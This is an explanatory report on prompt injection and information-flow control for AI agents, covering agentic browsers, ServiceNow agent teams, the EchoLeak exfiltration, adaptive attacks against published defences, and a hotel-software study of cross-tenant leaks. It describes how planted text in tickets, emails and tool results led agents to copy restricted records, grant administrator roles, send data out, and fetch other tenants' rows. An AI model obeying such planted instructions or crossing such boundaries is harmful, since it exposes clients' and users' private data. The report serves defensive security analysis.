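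Web browsers apply the *same-origin policy*, under which a page from one origin (roughly, one website) can't read or operate a page from another. An AI agent that reads and acts on both pages can carry information between them. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven browsers with built-in agents in January and February 2026. On ChatGPT Atlas in its agent mode, they got the agent to include another site's embedded content in a summary and enter that summary on the attacker's page. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet met the preconditions for the same attack, so a successful injection there would also break the separation between sites.

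The tests don't show how often an injection would succeed in those three, and OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a complete injection attack. The demonstrated route also works only if a sensitive site allows other pages to embed it. The comparison between products is still useful. The most restrictive browsers gave the agent limited information about a page in a fixed format, which strengthened the boundary but made the agent less capable.

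### Who may grant an exception?

R declassifies information when it publishes a letter based on A's draft, and copying a rate from the web into a template needs an endorsement. An employee who approves a template containing both A's wording and a figure from a web page makes both exceptions at once, and should check that the wording reveals nothing about A and that the figure is right.

A lattice of labels doesn't specify who has the authority to release data. Often an administrator can release anybody's data. In *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (1997), Myers and Liskov let each owner of the data control its own part of the label. Each part is a policy that names the owner and the readers that owner allows. A person may read the data only if every policy allows it.

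The firm's comparison of A's and B's staff costs would have the label

{A: A, firm; B: B, firm}.

Only the firm appears in both policies, so only the firm may read the report. If A agrees to show its figures to B, it can change its own policy:

{A: A, B, firm; B: B, firm}.

B may now read the report. A still can't, because B's policy doesn't include A, and A has no power to change that.

Myers and Liskov's example also concerns taxes. Bob gives his income details to a program whose author, the preparer, has a private database. The finished tax form draws on both, so it carries both Bob's policy and the preparer's. The preparer can remove its own policy once it is satisfied that the form doesn't reveal the database, but it can't remove Bob's, so the form can go only to Bob. This deals with Saltzer and Schroeder's worry about the tax adviser and the mailing-list firm.

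In practice, an accounting firm's clients rarely manage labels themselves. They sign a contract, and the firm acts for them. The model is still useful inside the firm's software because it separates the authority to release A's data from the authority to release B's, and a session working for B has no reason to hold the authority to release A's data.

### Keeping the attacker out of the decision

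Having the authority to release information isn't enough if an attacker can steer how the system uses that authority. *Robust Declassification* (Zdancewic and Myers, 2001) describes this problem and calls a system's releases *robust* if an attacker who interferes with the system learns no more than one who only watches.

Suppose the firm reports the number of A's employees to an industry survey, and the attacker reads the survey and also controls a web page that the assistant visits. Let out(*s*, *w*) be what the attacker sees when A's records are *s* and the page's text is *w*. The releases are robust if, for all records *s* and *s*′ and all texts *w* and *w*′,

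out(*s*, *w*) = out(*s*′, *w*) implies out(*s*, *w*′) = out(*s*′, *w*′).

The condition requires that if the attacker can't distinguish two possible sets of records with one version of the page, they must not be able to with any other version. Suppose A has 12 employees, and its director earns either 90,000 or 120,000. With an ordinary page, the survey shows 12 in both cases. If a planted instruction gets the assistant to send the salary to the survey, the attacker can tell the two cases apart and the condition fails.

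Having a fixed program, instead of the assistant, release the field called "number of employees" is not robust if the assistant still fills in the field. An injection can make the assistant write the salary there, and the program will release it. *Enforcing Robust Declassification* (Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, 2004) requires that attackers influence neither the decision to release data nor the data released. The firm could meet this requirement by having the program count the entries in A's payroll directly.

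Strict robustness would rule out some services people need, such as password checks. A password check reveals whether a guess was right, and the guess may come from an attacker. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic allow for this by explicitly endorsing the guess, which lets it influence the release at one marked place. A client's question to the assistant needs similar treatment. B's question may select among B's own records, but it should not influence anything drawn from A's.

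### Agents that recruit one another

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to keep support tickets and other internal records. Its AI agents can delegate work, and ServiceNow's *Understand the Now Assist AI agents* describes a component called the Orchestrator that moves information and tasks between them. In 2025 Aaron Costello of AppOmni, a security company that sells a monitoring product for such agents, found that three defaults together let agents enlist one another. The available language models supported discovery, the platform put agents published to the same chat assistant into one team, and it marked each published agent as discoverable. An administrator who published ten agents this way would let each one call the other nine, creating 90 permitted flows without listing any of them.

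Costello gave an administrator two agents. One read and categorized tickets, and the other could read, create and update records. He then filed a ticket containing planted instructions from an account that couldn't read other people's tickets. When the administrator asked for that ticket to be categorized, the first agent enlisted the second, which copied a restricted ticket into Costello's own, where he could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, he got an agent to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email out the contents of records.

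No access check failed, because the agents ran with the administrator's entitlement, and she was allowed both to read the restricted ticket and to edit Costello's. Together, those permissions let information flow from the restricted ticket to the attacker. The release was also not at all robust, because the attacker's text determined both which ticket was copied and where it was copied to.

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation. In The Hacker News (2025), Costello agreed that it "isn't a bug in the AI" and blamed the default settings. ServiceNow's position has some merit, since customers want delegation and administrators can change the settings. But AppOmni reports that many users don't realize the platform has grouped their agents, and a flow nobody knows about can hardly count as explicitly permitted. AppOmni recommends splitting agents into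 small teams, each for one task. Dividing ten agents into five teams of two would leave ten directions open instead of 90. AppOmni also recommends that a person approve each use of a powerful tool, because the attacks worked only when tools ran automatically.

ServiceNow has since documented tighter controls around each agent. Its *Now Assist AI agents release notes* list access rules for who may discover and start an agent, and *role masking*, which limits the roles an agent can inherit from its user. A post by ServiceNow employee Victor Chen dates role masking to December 2025, and ServiceNow's *Role masking in AI agents* still describes it in September 2026. According to ServiceNow's *AiAgent* developer reference, every agent must have an access rule and, unless it runs as one fixed user, a list of roles it may inherit. Tools default to "copilot" mode, but the reference's complete example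 sets all three of its tools to "autopilot".

These controls are closer to default-deny, but they have gaps. The compulsory access rule may admit any logged-in user, or the public. ServiceNow's *Enable Role Masking for Agents* lists the masking setting as on by default but with a fallback value of off, and tells administrators to make sure the setting exists. If it is missing, agents would presumably inherit every role their user has.

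Role masking would probably have stopped an agent from granting the administrator role, if that role was not on its list. It might not have protected the restricted ticket, because an agent that manages tickets needs a role that can open them. The permitted flow between the two agents is a separate issue. ServiceNow's *Microsoft Teams channel management AI agent* (August 2026) shows that access by third-party agents is off by default for at least one supplied agent. ServiceNow's settings reference, which now calls the product ServiceNow Otto, gives no such default for discovery between agents on the same team, but it does show that those agents share short-term memory within a conversation unless someone turns this off.

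### Sites an agent may read or act on

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's *Agent Origin Sets*, which limit the websites that its Gemini model can use while working in the browser. For each task, a gating function sorts the relevant sites into two sets. Gemini may read the sites in both sets, but may click and type only on those in the second. If a page embeds content from a site in neither set, such as an advertisement, the browser doesn't show that content to Gemini.

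The sets define a flow graph. Information may go from any site in either set to any site where the agent can type. With *r* read-only sites and *w* writable ones, that makes

*w* × (*r* + *w* − 1)

arrows. Three read-only sites and two writable ones give 2 × 4 = 8 of the 20 possible flows. Here the closure adds nothing, because no arrow leads into a read-only site and every writable site already receives from all the others. Whoever reviews the two sets can therefore see all of their consequences, which was not true of the accounting firm's list.

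Google's first release was simpler and tracked only the writable set. If a task needs the same five sites and all of them have to be in that set, all 20 flows are open. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested Chrome's agent about two months after Parker's post and found that it could be used between sites, which fits this gap between the design and the first release.

Google also tries to keep attackers away from the gating decision. Before the agent visits a new site, a separate model checks whether the site is relevant, without reading any web content. This resembles the requirement of robust declassification but is weaker, because the main model proposes the site and has read the web. An attacker who influences the proposal therefore still has some influence on the list, and Parker claims only that web content can't poison the checking model *directly*. An address that the model writes could contain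 private data, so Google relies on a fixed rule for that route instead, and Chrome allows only addresses that are already known and public.

### Who keeps the list?

At ServiceNow's customers, an administrator lists the permitted flows for one agent at a time. ServiceNow's *Define security controls for an AI agent* covers how she sets who can discover or invoke the agent and what data it can reach, and ServiceNow's *Select channels and status for an AI agent* covers how she chooses the chat assistants that may call it. The AppOmni attack, however, depended on what two agents could do together. In Chrome, a model writes a new list for each task, which saves the user work but means that no person has reviewed the list before the agent starts.

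Reviewing one new entry by itself has the same weakness. Suppose the accounting firm's list has only A → T, W → T and A → F, and somebody asks for T → B so that B can get standard letters. This harmless-looking entry opens three flows, including the leak and the injection route. A new arrow from *x* to *y* can let information flow from *x*, and every domain that can reach *x*, to *y* and every domain *y* can reach. If ten domains can reach *x* and *y* can reach five others, one new entry may open 11 × 6 = 66 flows. A reviewer should see the closure before and after the change, and approve the difference.

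The number of flows also depends on the type of entry added. In the Chrome example with three read-only and two writable sites, adding a read-only site raises the number from 8 to 10, while adding a writable one raises it to 15.

Exceptions accumulate because people add them to solve a problem and have no problem to solve by removing them. A flow that the firm permitted for one letter stays open once the letter is done, and after a year no one can say which tasks would break without it. Stricter defaults for new agents don't close these old flows, which is why Chen wrote in the post that ServiceNow's customers should review the access settings of their existing agents.

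If each exception had an expiry date, it would close unless someone justified renewing it. Suppose the firm opens W → T for two weeks while it updates its templates with the new tax rates. After that, the software refuses further updates, and anyone who still needs the exception has to ask again and give a reason.

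## Why does a language model mix data and instructions from different sources?

The software that refuses an expired exception controls flows between domains, so it can stop the assistant from opening a web page or saving a template. But once a session for client A has opened both A's letter and a web page, both texts are in the same context window, and the model has no list of which text may affect which.

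### One sequence of tokens

A language model works on *tokens*, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. Before each call, the runtime joins all the text in the context window into a single sequence of tokens *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ. From this sequence the model computes a probability for every token that could come next:

*P*(*x*ₙ₊₁ | *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ).

The runtime picks one of the model's candidates for the next token, adds it to the end of the sequence and calls the model again. David C writes that "there is only ever 'next token'". The formula for predicting it does not distinguish tokens that give orders from tokens that supply facts.

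Most current models combine the tokens through a mechanism called *attention*. When the model processes token *i*, it gives every token *j* up to that point a score *s*ᵢⱼ for relevance, and turns the scores into weights:

*w*ᵢⱼ = exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*s*ᵢₖ).

The model then blends information from all those tokens in proportion to their weights. Each weight comes from an exponential, which is always positive, so no weight is exactly zero. If a token in the system prompt scores 10 points higher than one on the web page, it gets about 22,000 times the weight, but the web page still affects the result. The scores also depend on the text itself, so whoever wrote the page has some control over them. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes injection as a competition for attention, in which planted text draws weight away from the system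 prompt.

Engineers can force an attention weight to zero, as they already do to stop the model from looking ahead at later tokens. They could hide the web page in the same way, but then the assistant couldn't copy the tax rate from it. The firm wants the rate to affect A's letter and any orders to the assistant on the page to have no effect, but both reach the letter through the same weights.

To help chat models tell sources apart, the runtime marks each part of the input as coming from the developer, the user or a tool. Training then includes many examples in which the model follows the developer's text when sources conflict. But the markers are tokens too. They change the model's output probabilities because it has learned to treat them as important, and no separate mechanism enforces them. Ordinary software can prevent an outsider from inserting a genuine marker, but not from writing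 text that sounds like the developer's.

A language model has no input field whose contents it always treats as data and never as instructions. Databases do, and this solved a similar problem called *SQL injection*, in which an attacker types a database command into a field meant for, say, a surname. In a *parameterised query*, the programmer fixes the command in advance and leaves a blank for the surname. The database treats whatever the attacker types there as a value and never runs it.

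The firm's runtime may well have labelled the web page as public and untrusted, but that label is in the runtime's records, and the model's computation doesn't use it. If the runtime writes "untrusted" above the page, it adds another token to the model's input, which may make the model less likely to follow instructions in the page. Software around the model can still use the label to restrict what the session does next, but it can't remove the page's influence on text the model has already produced. If both clients' files are in the context window, nothing inside the model keeps client B's figures out of an answer for client A.

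Even a perfect reader would sometimes struggle to tell data from instructions, because some data contains instructions that the assistant is supposed to follow. For example, an employee may ask the assistant to "do what the tax office's letter asks". Wang and colleagues call such jobs context-dependent tasks and found that most tests of injection defences leave them out. A defence that ignores every instruction in a document therefore looks better in those tests than it would in real use.

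### A deputy that can't tell who is asking

Norm Hardy described an older version of this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write to a system folder on a shared commercial computer because it kept usage statistics there. The same folder held the billing records. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user named the billing file, which he had no permission to change, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite it.

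One fix is to have the user supply her own permission along with the file name, so that the compiler can write only where she could. This works because the compiler can identify which part of its input came from the user. When a language model requests a tool, the request may depend on every text in the context window, and nobody can tell which of them prompted it. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". He argues that developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but can only reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks on a language model.

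Until 2023, most work on prompt injection assumed the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, put the attacker's instructions in material the model would retrieve while working for someone else, and named this indirect prompt injection. They compared processing a stranger's text to running a stranger's code. In one demonstration, hidden text on a web page influenced the Bing chat assistant in the browser's sidebar. Their demonstrations were qualitative, but they anticipated much of what followed, including injections that persist in an assistant's memory and attacks on assistants that read email, look up private data and send it out.

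### EchoLeak: four crossings

Two years later, such an attack worked on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats. Only people inside an organisation can use it, but anyone can send them an email. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at Aim Labs, part of a company that sells protection for AI systems, used one email to exploit the vulnerability (CVE-2025-32711) and get data out.

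| Crossing | What happened | What should have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside world to mailbox | The attacker emailed an employee | A classifier that screens for injections passed the email, which read like advice to a human colleague |
| Mailbox to context window | The employee asked Copilot about an ordinary work topic, and its search retrieved the email | The permission check succeeded, because the email was in the employee's own mailbox |
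| Email to internal files | The email's instructions made the model pick out sensitive material from the rest of the context | Nothing inside the model separates the two |
| Context window to outside server | Copilot's answer included the address of an image, with the data inside the address, and the browser fetched it automatically | A link filter missed the address, and the browser's list of approved sites allowed the request |

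The permission check in the second row worked as designed. It protected confidentiality by confirming that the employee was allowed to read the email. But nobody had considered whether putting a stranger's email in the same context as her company's files was a risk to integrity.

The last crossing resembles the accounting firm's problem with its template library. The browser followed a default-deny rule and fetched images only from listed sites. But the list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch material from other servers, so the browser could reach the attacker through Teams.

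Ravia calls the attack "zero-click" because the employee only had to use Copilot normally, without clicking on anything. The attack could reach whatever was in the context window, such as the chat history and the files Copilot had just fetched, but not everything the employee was entitled to see. The email could, however, steer the model towards the most sensitive material in the context window.

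According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim Labs reported the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finalised a patch that May. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, and Aim Labs knew of none. EchoLeak is evidence that the whole path existed in a widely used product, but there is no report that a criminal used it.

Ravia calls the third crossing an *LLM scope violation*. It occurs when instructions from an untrusted input make the model attend to trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. He wants a narrower term than "prompt injection" so that developers can build defences against this particular pattern. He compares the email to a low-privilege program that gets a more privileged program to open files for it, which is the same problem as Hardy's confused deputy.

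The definition is useful for describing the attack but hard to apply to the model itself. A model with an email and a payroll file in one context attends to both in every session, including harmless ones. Developers can test whether changing the email's text changes what leaves the system. This is close to the condition for robust declassification, and testing it requires observing the outputs. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) likewise proposes remedies that are mostly outside the model, including dividing the prompt into parts, basing access on where data came from, and tightening the browser's list of allowed sites.

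### When the attacker adapts

Microsoft's classifier is one kind of defence against planted instructions. Other kinds mark the untrusted text, train the model to ignore instructions in it, or run a hidden test to check whether the text has taken control of the model. Many of these defences scored well against fixed collections of known attacks.

A real attacker can study a defence and change the attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to them. Ten of the defences bear on prompt injection. The other two were designed only against *jailbreaks*, in which users try to get a model to break its own rules. Each automated attack repeatedly proposed candidate texts, scored how close each one came to working, and used the best to propose more. For most of the agent defences, a language model wrote the new candidates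 after reading the results of earlier ones. The researchers also ran a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

| Defence | How it works | Scenarios where the adaptive attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark parts of the input, or repeat the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on example attacks | 96% |
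| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate filter flags suspicious text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate filter flags suspicious text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time without the user's request, and flags any tool call that it repeats | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

MetaSecAlign had reported that fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, and the two defences in the first row let through as little as 1% of them. StruQ, another method that trains the model to keep instructions and data apart, failed in every case tested, usually because the planted text imitated a system prompt. Many successful injections looked like ordinary office notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also have blocked legitimate documents.

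These percentages count the scenarios in which the search eventually found a text that worked, so they don't mean that nine out of ten malicious emails would work. In the human contest, most individual submissions failed. On one task with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, MELON cut the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%. This helps a lot against an attacker who tries once, but contestants still beat every challenge in the study.

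Nasr and colleagues also gave the attacker plenty of computing power and, in attacks on filters, let it see how confident the filter was. Someone who emails an accounting firm gets no such feedback, but could buy the same product to practise on, or practise on another model. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) took attacks that had succeeded against one model in a public competition and tried them on others. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant of the competition's 13 models, succeeded 44 to 81% of the time on other models. None of the attacks that had beaten the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, so practising on an easy target doesn't help much against a hard one.

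Defenders may also be able to see an attacker practicing on the real target. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts to refine an attack.

*AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences with an adaptive attack that needs only a few queries. PIGuard had blocked all the fixed attacks on the small model GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of the adaptive attacks succeeded against it. Some defences that restrict what the whole system can do, instead of trying to recognise bad text, still gave protection.

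### What the newest models resist

Models have improved a great deal since those defences appeared, and many crude injections no longer work. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports results from the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. No attack on its browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. In a more general test with the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. TechFeed gives the card's figure for a single attempt as 0.2%.

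The success rate of prompt injection depends as much on the setting as on the model. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.8's system card gives a rate of 7.03% for single attempts in a coding environment, or 2.09% with Anthropic's additional safeguards. In a browser, the rate was about 31% before safeguards. A firm that relied only on the coding figure would badly underestimate the risk to an assistant that reads web pages.

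Models from different developers vary even more. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from Gray Swan's public tracker, launched in December 2026. Within 15 attacks, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

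Google DeepMind's own researchers obtained a much worse result for Argon. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) built 100 scenarios in which an agent works on one task, such as booking a tutor, while an attacker tries to make it call an unrelated tool, such as one that records blood pressure. An attack counted only if the agent called that tool with almost exactly the details the attacker wanted. Sixteen AI agents, divided into eight teams, searched for an attack text that worked, sharing notes and testing up to 320 candidates per scenario.

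When Argon also ran the attack, the Argon defender resisted in 87% of scenarios over the first 150 tests and in 66% over the full budget. Gemini 3.6 Flash and three open models (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) each resisted in only 1%. When weaker Gemini models ran the attack, Argon resisted in at least 99% of scenarios within 150 tests, so a model that looks safe today may become easier to break as better attacking models appear, even if it doesn't change.

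The results probably look worse than they would in a real deployment, because the researchers had switched off Google's defences outside the model and the tool calls they asked for were harmless. A model trained to recognise theft might ignore a request to send out A's accounts but carry out a pointless request to record a number. The researchers chose harmless goals to separate resistance to planted instructions from knowledge of what is dangerous, and they note that harmless steps can add up to a harmful action. In a smaller test on Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's outside defences on, the attack succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 queries each, so those defences helped but didn't stop every attack.

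Developers can feed such attacks back into training. Nasr and colleagues argue that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't generalise, but that producing new attacks during training has worked for image models. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar system for its browser agent. OpenAI trains one model to attack the agent, lets it try each idea in a simulator and shows it the agent's full reasoning, which outsiders can't see. OpenAI then trains the agent against the attacks that worked. In one case, the attacking model planted an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of the out-of-office reply the user had requested.

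Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training agents on more attacks left them easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain one attack repeated many times.

### Can anyone promise a solution?

Neither OpenAI nor the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects a complete fix. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to online scams. It said the nature of the problem makes deterministic guarantees difficult. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the company's newest models had reached the top of the usual robustness tests, and that it had trained a stronger automated attacker to find weaknesses those tests missed.

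David C, writing for the Centre in the same month as OpenAI's first post, went somewhat further. He thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have a fix equivalent to the one for SQL injection, which became rare only after a decade of breaches led developers to adopt better defaults. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, it may not be a good use for a language model.

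The two positions are compatible, but they lead to different priorities. OpenAI, which sells the browser agent, emphasises making attacks rarer and harder to carry out, although it also advises users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need. David C assumes that an attack will eventually succeed and asks how much the attacker could then do. His is the better starting point for an assistant that keeps customers apart, because client B's only protection may be that the assistant ignores a sentence in client A's post.

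One could reasonably reply that firms already rely on people, who also fall for tricks. A convincing phone call can fool an accountant, but firms don't demand a mathematical guarantee against this before hiring one. A model that follows one planted instruction in 500 may be fooled less often than an accountant.

### A small rate and a large number

How much a low failure rate is worth depends on how much the system reads. Let *N* be the number of outside documents a service processes in a year, *f* the fraction that contain an injection and *p* the chance that the model follows one. The expected number of successful injections is

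*E* = *N* × *f* × *p*.

The following figures are illustrative, apart from *p*, which is the 0.2% single-attempt rate for Opus 5. Suppose a service used by many accounting firms reads a million outside documents a day, and one in 10,000 contains an injection. Then

*E* = 365,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.002 = 73

successful injections a year. A single firm that reads 1,000 documents a day would expect 0.073 a year, or about one in 14 years. Many small firms would accept that, and for them the improvement in recent models is worth having.

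The calculation treats injections as if they arrived at random. An attacker who wants A's accounts will keep trying, and chooses both the target and the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for how repetition affected that older model. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had been an independent draw with a 4.7% chance, the expected figures would have been

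1 − 0.953¹⁰ ≈ 38% and 1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

The measured rates are lower, which suggests that the model resists in some situations however often the attacker tries, and is fairly easy to fool in others. An attacker therefore gains by looking for the weak situations. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, only 0.5% of participants' attempts on the same model succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios.

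Unlike a model, a database permission check that blocks A's session from reading B's rows will keep blocking that request however often an attacker repeats or rewords it. Such checks can be wrong, as libvirt's faulty labels showed, but an engineer could find that flaw by reading the code, and a small correction removed it from every machine that ran the new version. Retraining a model, by contrast, changes the odds of a successful attack across all its inputs, and nobody can list the attacks that still work.

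A model's failures also tend to happen at the same time, because every customer of a service may be using the same model. Dziemian and colleagues found one attack template that, with minor changes, worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. The 73 failures a year are therefore unlikely to be spread evenly, at one every five days. There may be none for months, then many at once when somebody finds a text that works and sends it to every firm on the service.

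## Where must the boundary be enforced if the model cannot be trusted to respect it?

Planted text that works on every customer's assistant does much less damage if the underlying software refuses to fetch client B's records during a session for client A. In most business software, a program already has to name the tenant whose records it wants, and the server confirms that the user has a right to that tenant's data before returning anything. *The Stochastic Deputy*, a September 2026 preprint about hotel management software, explains why this check stops protecting tenants from each other when an AI agent chooses which tenant to name.

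### A correct check and the wrong client

The *tenant parameter* is the part of a request that names the tenant. For example, in the request "ten invoices, client A" at the accounting firm, the parameter is "client A". Let *E*(*p*) be the set of tenants in user *p*'s entitlement. When user *p*'s request names tenant *t*, the server returns *t*'s rows if *t* ∈ *E*(*p*) and refuses otherwise.

In ordinary software, code written by a programmer fills in the tenant *t*. An attacker who wants a different tenant has to change that code or steal the user's credentials. A language model fills in *t* from whatever is in its context window, which may include the attacker's text.

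Suppose a partner who may see all 50 clients asks the assistant to answer a letter for A, and a document in A's file contains a planted instruction to look up B's turnover. The agent requests B's records. The server finds B in the partner's entitlement and returns them, exactly as its programmers intended. One successful injection can therefore reach

Reachable(*p*) = ⋃ Rows(*t*), over all *t* ∈ *E*(*p*),

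which is every record of every client the partner may see. For a junior employee with one client, that is only A's data. The partner's session exposes 49 other clients as well.

The preprint calls an agent in this position a *stochastic deputy*, a variant of Hardy's confused deputy. It has more authority than the current request needs, and it selects which part to use. Its selection process can't guarantee a correct choice and may produce a different one the next time. The agent also receives instructions and data through the same channel.

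A warning in the prompt therefore can't guarantee that the agent will respect the boundary. Testing can't guarantee it either, since an agent that passes 1,000 tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate of about 0.3%. So the researchers assume that the attacker controls the agent completely, and look for a boundary that would still hold.

### Taking the tenant out of the request

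Their main remedy is to remove the tenant parameter from the agent's tools. A tool that took a hotel and a number of reservations now takes only the number, and the server gets the hotel from the user's login. A hijacked agent can still write another hotel's name in its output, but the tool has no parameter that accepts it.

This is one of five properties, which the preprint calls invariants, that the system has to maintain:

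| Invariant | Requirement | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Interface invariance | No tool accepts an input that selects a tenant | Planted text makes the agent ask for B |
| Context binding | The server learns the user's tenants only from a credential that the login service has signed | Someone edits a request to claim another tenant |
| Enforcement relocation | Software below the tools adds the tenant filter to every query | A programmer forgets the filter in a new tool |
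| Transitive scope closure | The filter covers every tenant-owned table a query touches | A query starts in A's rows and follows a link into B's |
| Egress minimisation | One function masks personal data in every result | A new tool returns phone numbers that the task doesn't need |

Links between tables are easy to overlook. A hotel database may keep reservations and guests in separate tables. A query that filters reservations by hotel but fetches each guest's details without a filter is safe only if the guest record belongs to the same hotel. In the system the researchers studied, a returning guest's booking at one hotel can point to a record that another hotel created. For the worst pair of tables, 15.72% of the rows crossed between hotels this way, and every crossing record they inspected contained a name and a telephone number. A different link from the same table crossed in only 0.0014%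 of rows, so an administrator has to measure the links to know which are dangerous.

The credential is also easy to misread. During development, the researchers found that their test for digits accepted Arabic-Indic and Devanagari numerals as well as 0 to 9, so two group names that looked different to an administrator could give access to the same hotel.

Masking reduces what a mistake would reveal, but it doesn't separate tenants. The system hides phone numbers but leaves guests' names visible because the front desk needs to know who is arriving. It recognises personal data by database column name, so it would miss a phone number typed into a comments column.

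### In the database or in one module

If each tool adds its own tenant filter, a system with 40 tools and 60 tables has up to 2,400 places where a programmer could forget one. A tool that is missing a filter raises no error and can return other tenants' data. A single filter could replace all of these separate filters, and there are two places to consider putting it.

One place to enforce the boundary is the database engine, as PostgreSQL does with row security. The hotel company uses MySQL, which has no such feature, so the researchers built *views*, virtual tables that show only the permitted rows. The assistant's database account can read the views but not the tables behind them. If a programmer's query goes straight to a table, the engine returns an error instead of data.

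The other is a single module in the application that all queries must pass through. It adds the filter to each query and stops with an error if a programmer gives it a handwritten one. A company can install this without altering its database, but the module's account can still read every row, so any code that opens its own connection to the database bypasses the filter and can read every tenant's data.

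The researchers consider the database engine a safer place to enforce the boundary than the module, and their software won't start until an operator has chosen one of them. The company itself uses the module because changes to its production database need formal approval. The researchers have seen the engine refuse direct access to a table, but only on a local copy of the database.

Enforcement in the database engine can also fail. On MySQL, the application's account can overwrite the variable that lists the permitted tenants, whereas SQL Server can lock the equivalent setting. Reusing open database connections across requests, which applications commonly do to save time, creates another weakness. If a connection still carries A's permissions when B's session receives it, a correct query returns A's rows to B, and nothing in the log looks unusual.

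The company avoids this leak by opening a new connection for every request. Each connection took 638 milliseconds to open, about 21 times as long as a typical query, though this was measured over a private network link that other companies might not need. The researchers now think it would be better to reuse connections and reset the permissions each time, but a faulty reset would cause the same leak.

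The stronger option was also faster for a user with 20 hotels, with a query taking about 1.5 seconds through the views and 10.1 seconds through the module. Somewhere between 10 and 15 hotels, MySQL switched to a much slower search method for the module's queries. The researchers attribute this to a missing index, which they couldn't add to the copy they were testing, so the gap may reflect this database more than the two designs.

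Both filters also hide rows with no recorded tenant, which made up more than three quarters of one large table. As with the rows that PostgreSQL hides, no error appears, so an assistant that sums the table will report a total that is far too low.

### Which agents crossed, and how

The experiment tested the effect of the tenant parameter in 373 trials with eight model configurations from five providers. Each agent worked for one hotel on behalf of a user who was authorized to access three. A trial counted as a leak if the server's log showed that a tool had returned a row from another hotel, whatever the agent said it had done.

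Some agents had a tool with a tenant parameter and a correct entitlement check, some had a tool without the parameter, and others had the parameter and a standing rule in the prompt never to retrieve another hotel's data.

The requests also varied. The *plausible pretext* was an ordinary message in which the user said they were preparing a comparison and asked for the same figures for another hotel. The overt injections were either a fake system directive in the user's message or an instruction hidden in a guest note that the tool returned. The table shows the number of leaks out of the total number of trials, excluding three harmless control trials.

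| Model | Parameter, pretext | Parameter, overt injection | No parameter, pretext | Prompt rule, pretext | No parameter or prompt rule, overt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 18/18 | 0/26 | 0/13 | 0/18 | 0/48 |
| GPT-5.6, three versions | 0/15 | 0/30 | 0/15 | 0/15 | 0/60 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3/3 | 18/36 | 1/13 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3/3 | 27/36 | 11/13 | – | – |
| Two small open models | 2/2 | 1/4 | 0/2 | – | – |
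| **Total** | **26/41** | **46/132** | **12/56** | **0/33** | **0/108** |

With the parameter and the pretext, agents tried to read another hotel's data in 26 of 41 trials, and the server allowed all 26. Its code serves data for any hotel the user is entitled to access, so it would allow every such attempt. How often agents will try is uncertain. The three GPT-5.6 versions never did, and all the other models did every time, so the overall rate of 63% depends mostly on which models the researchers included.

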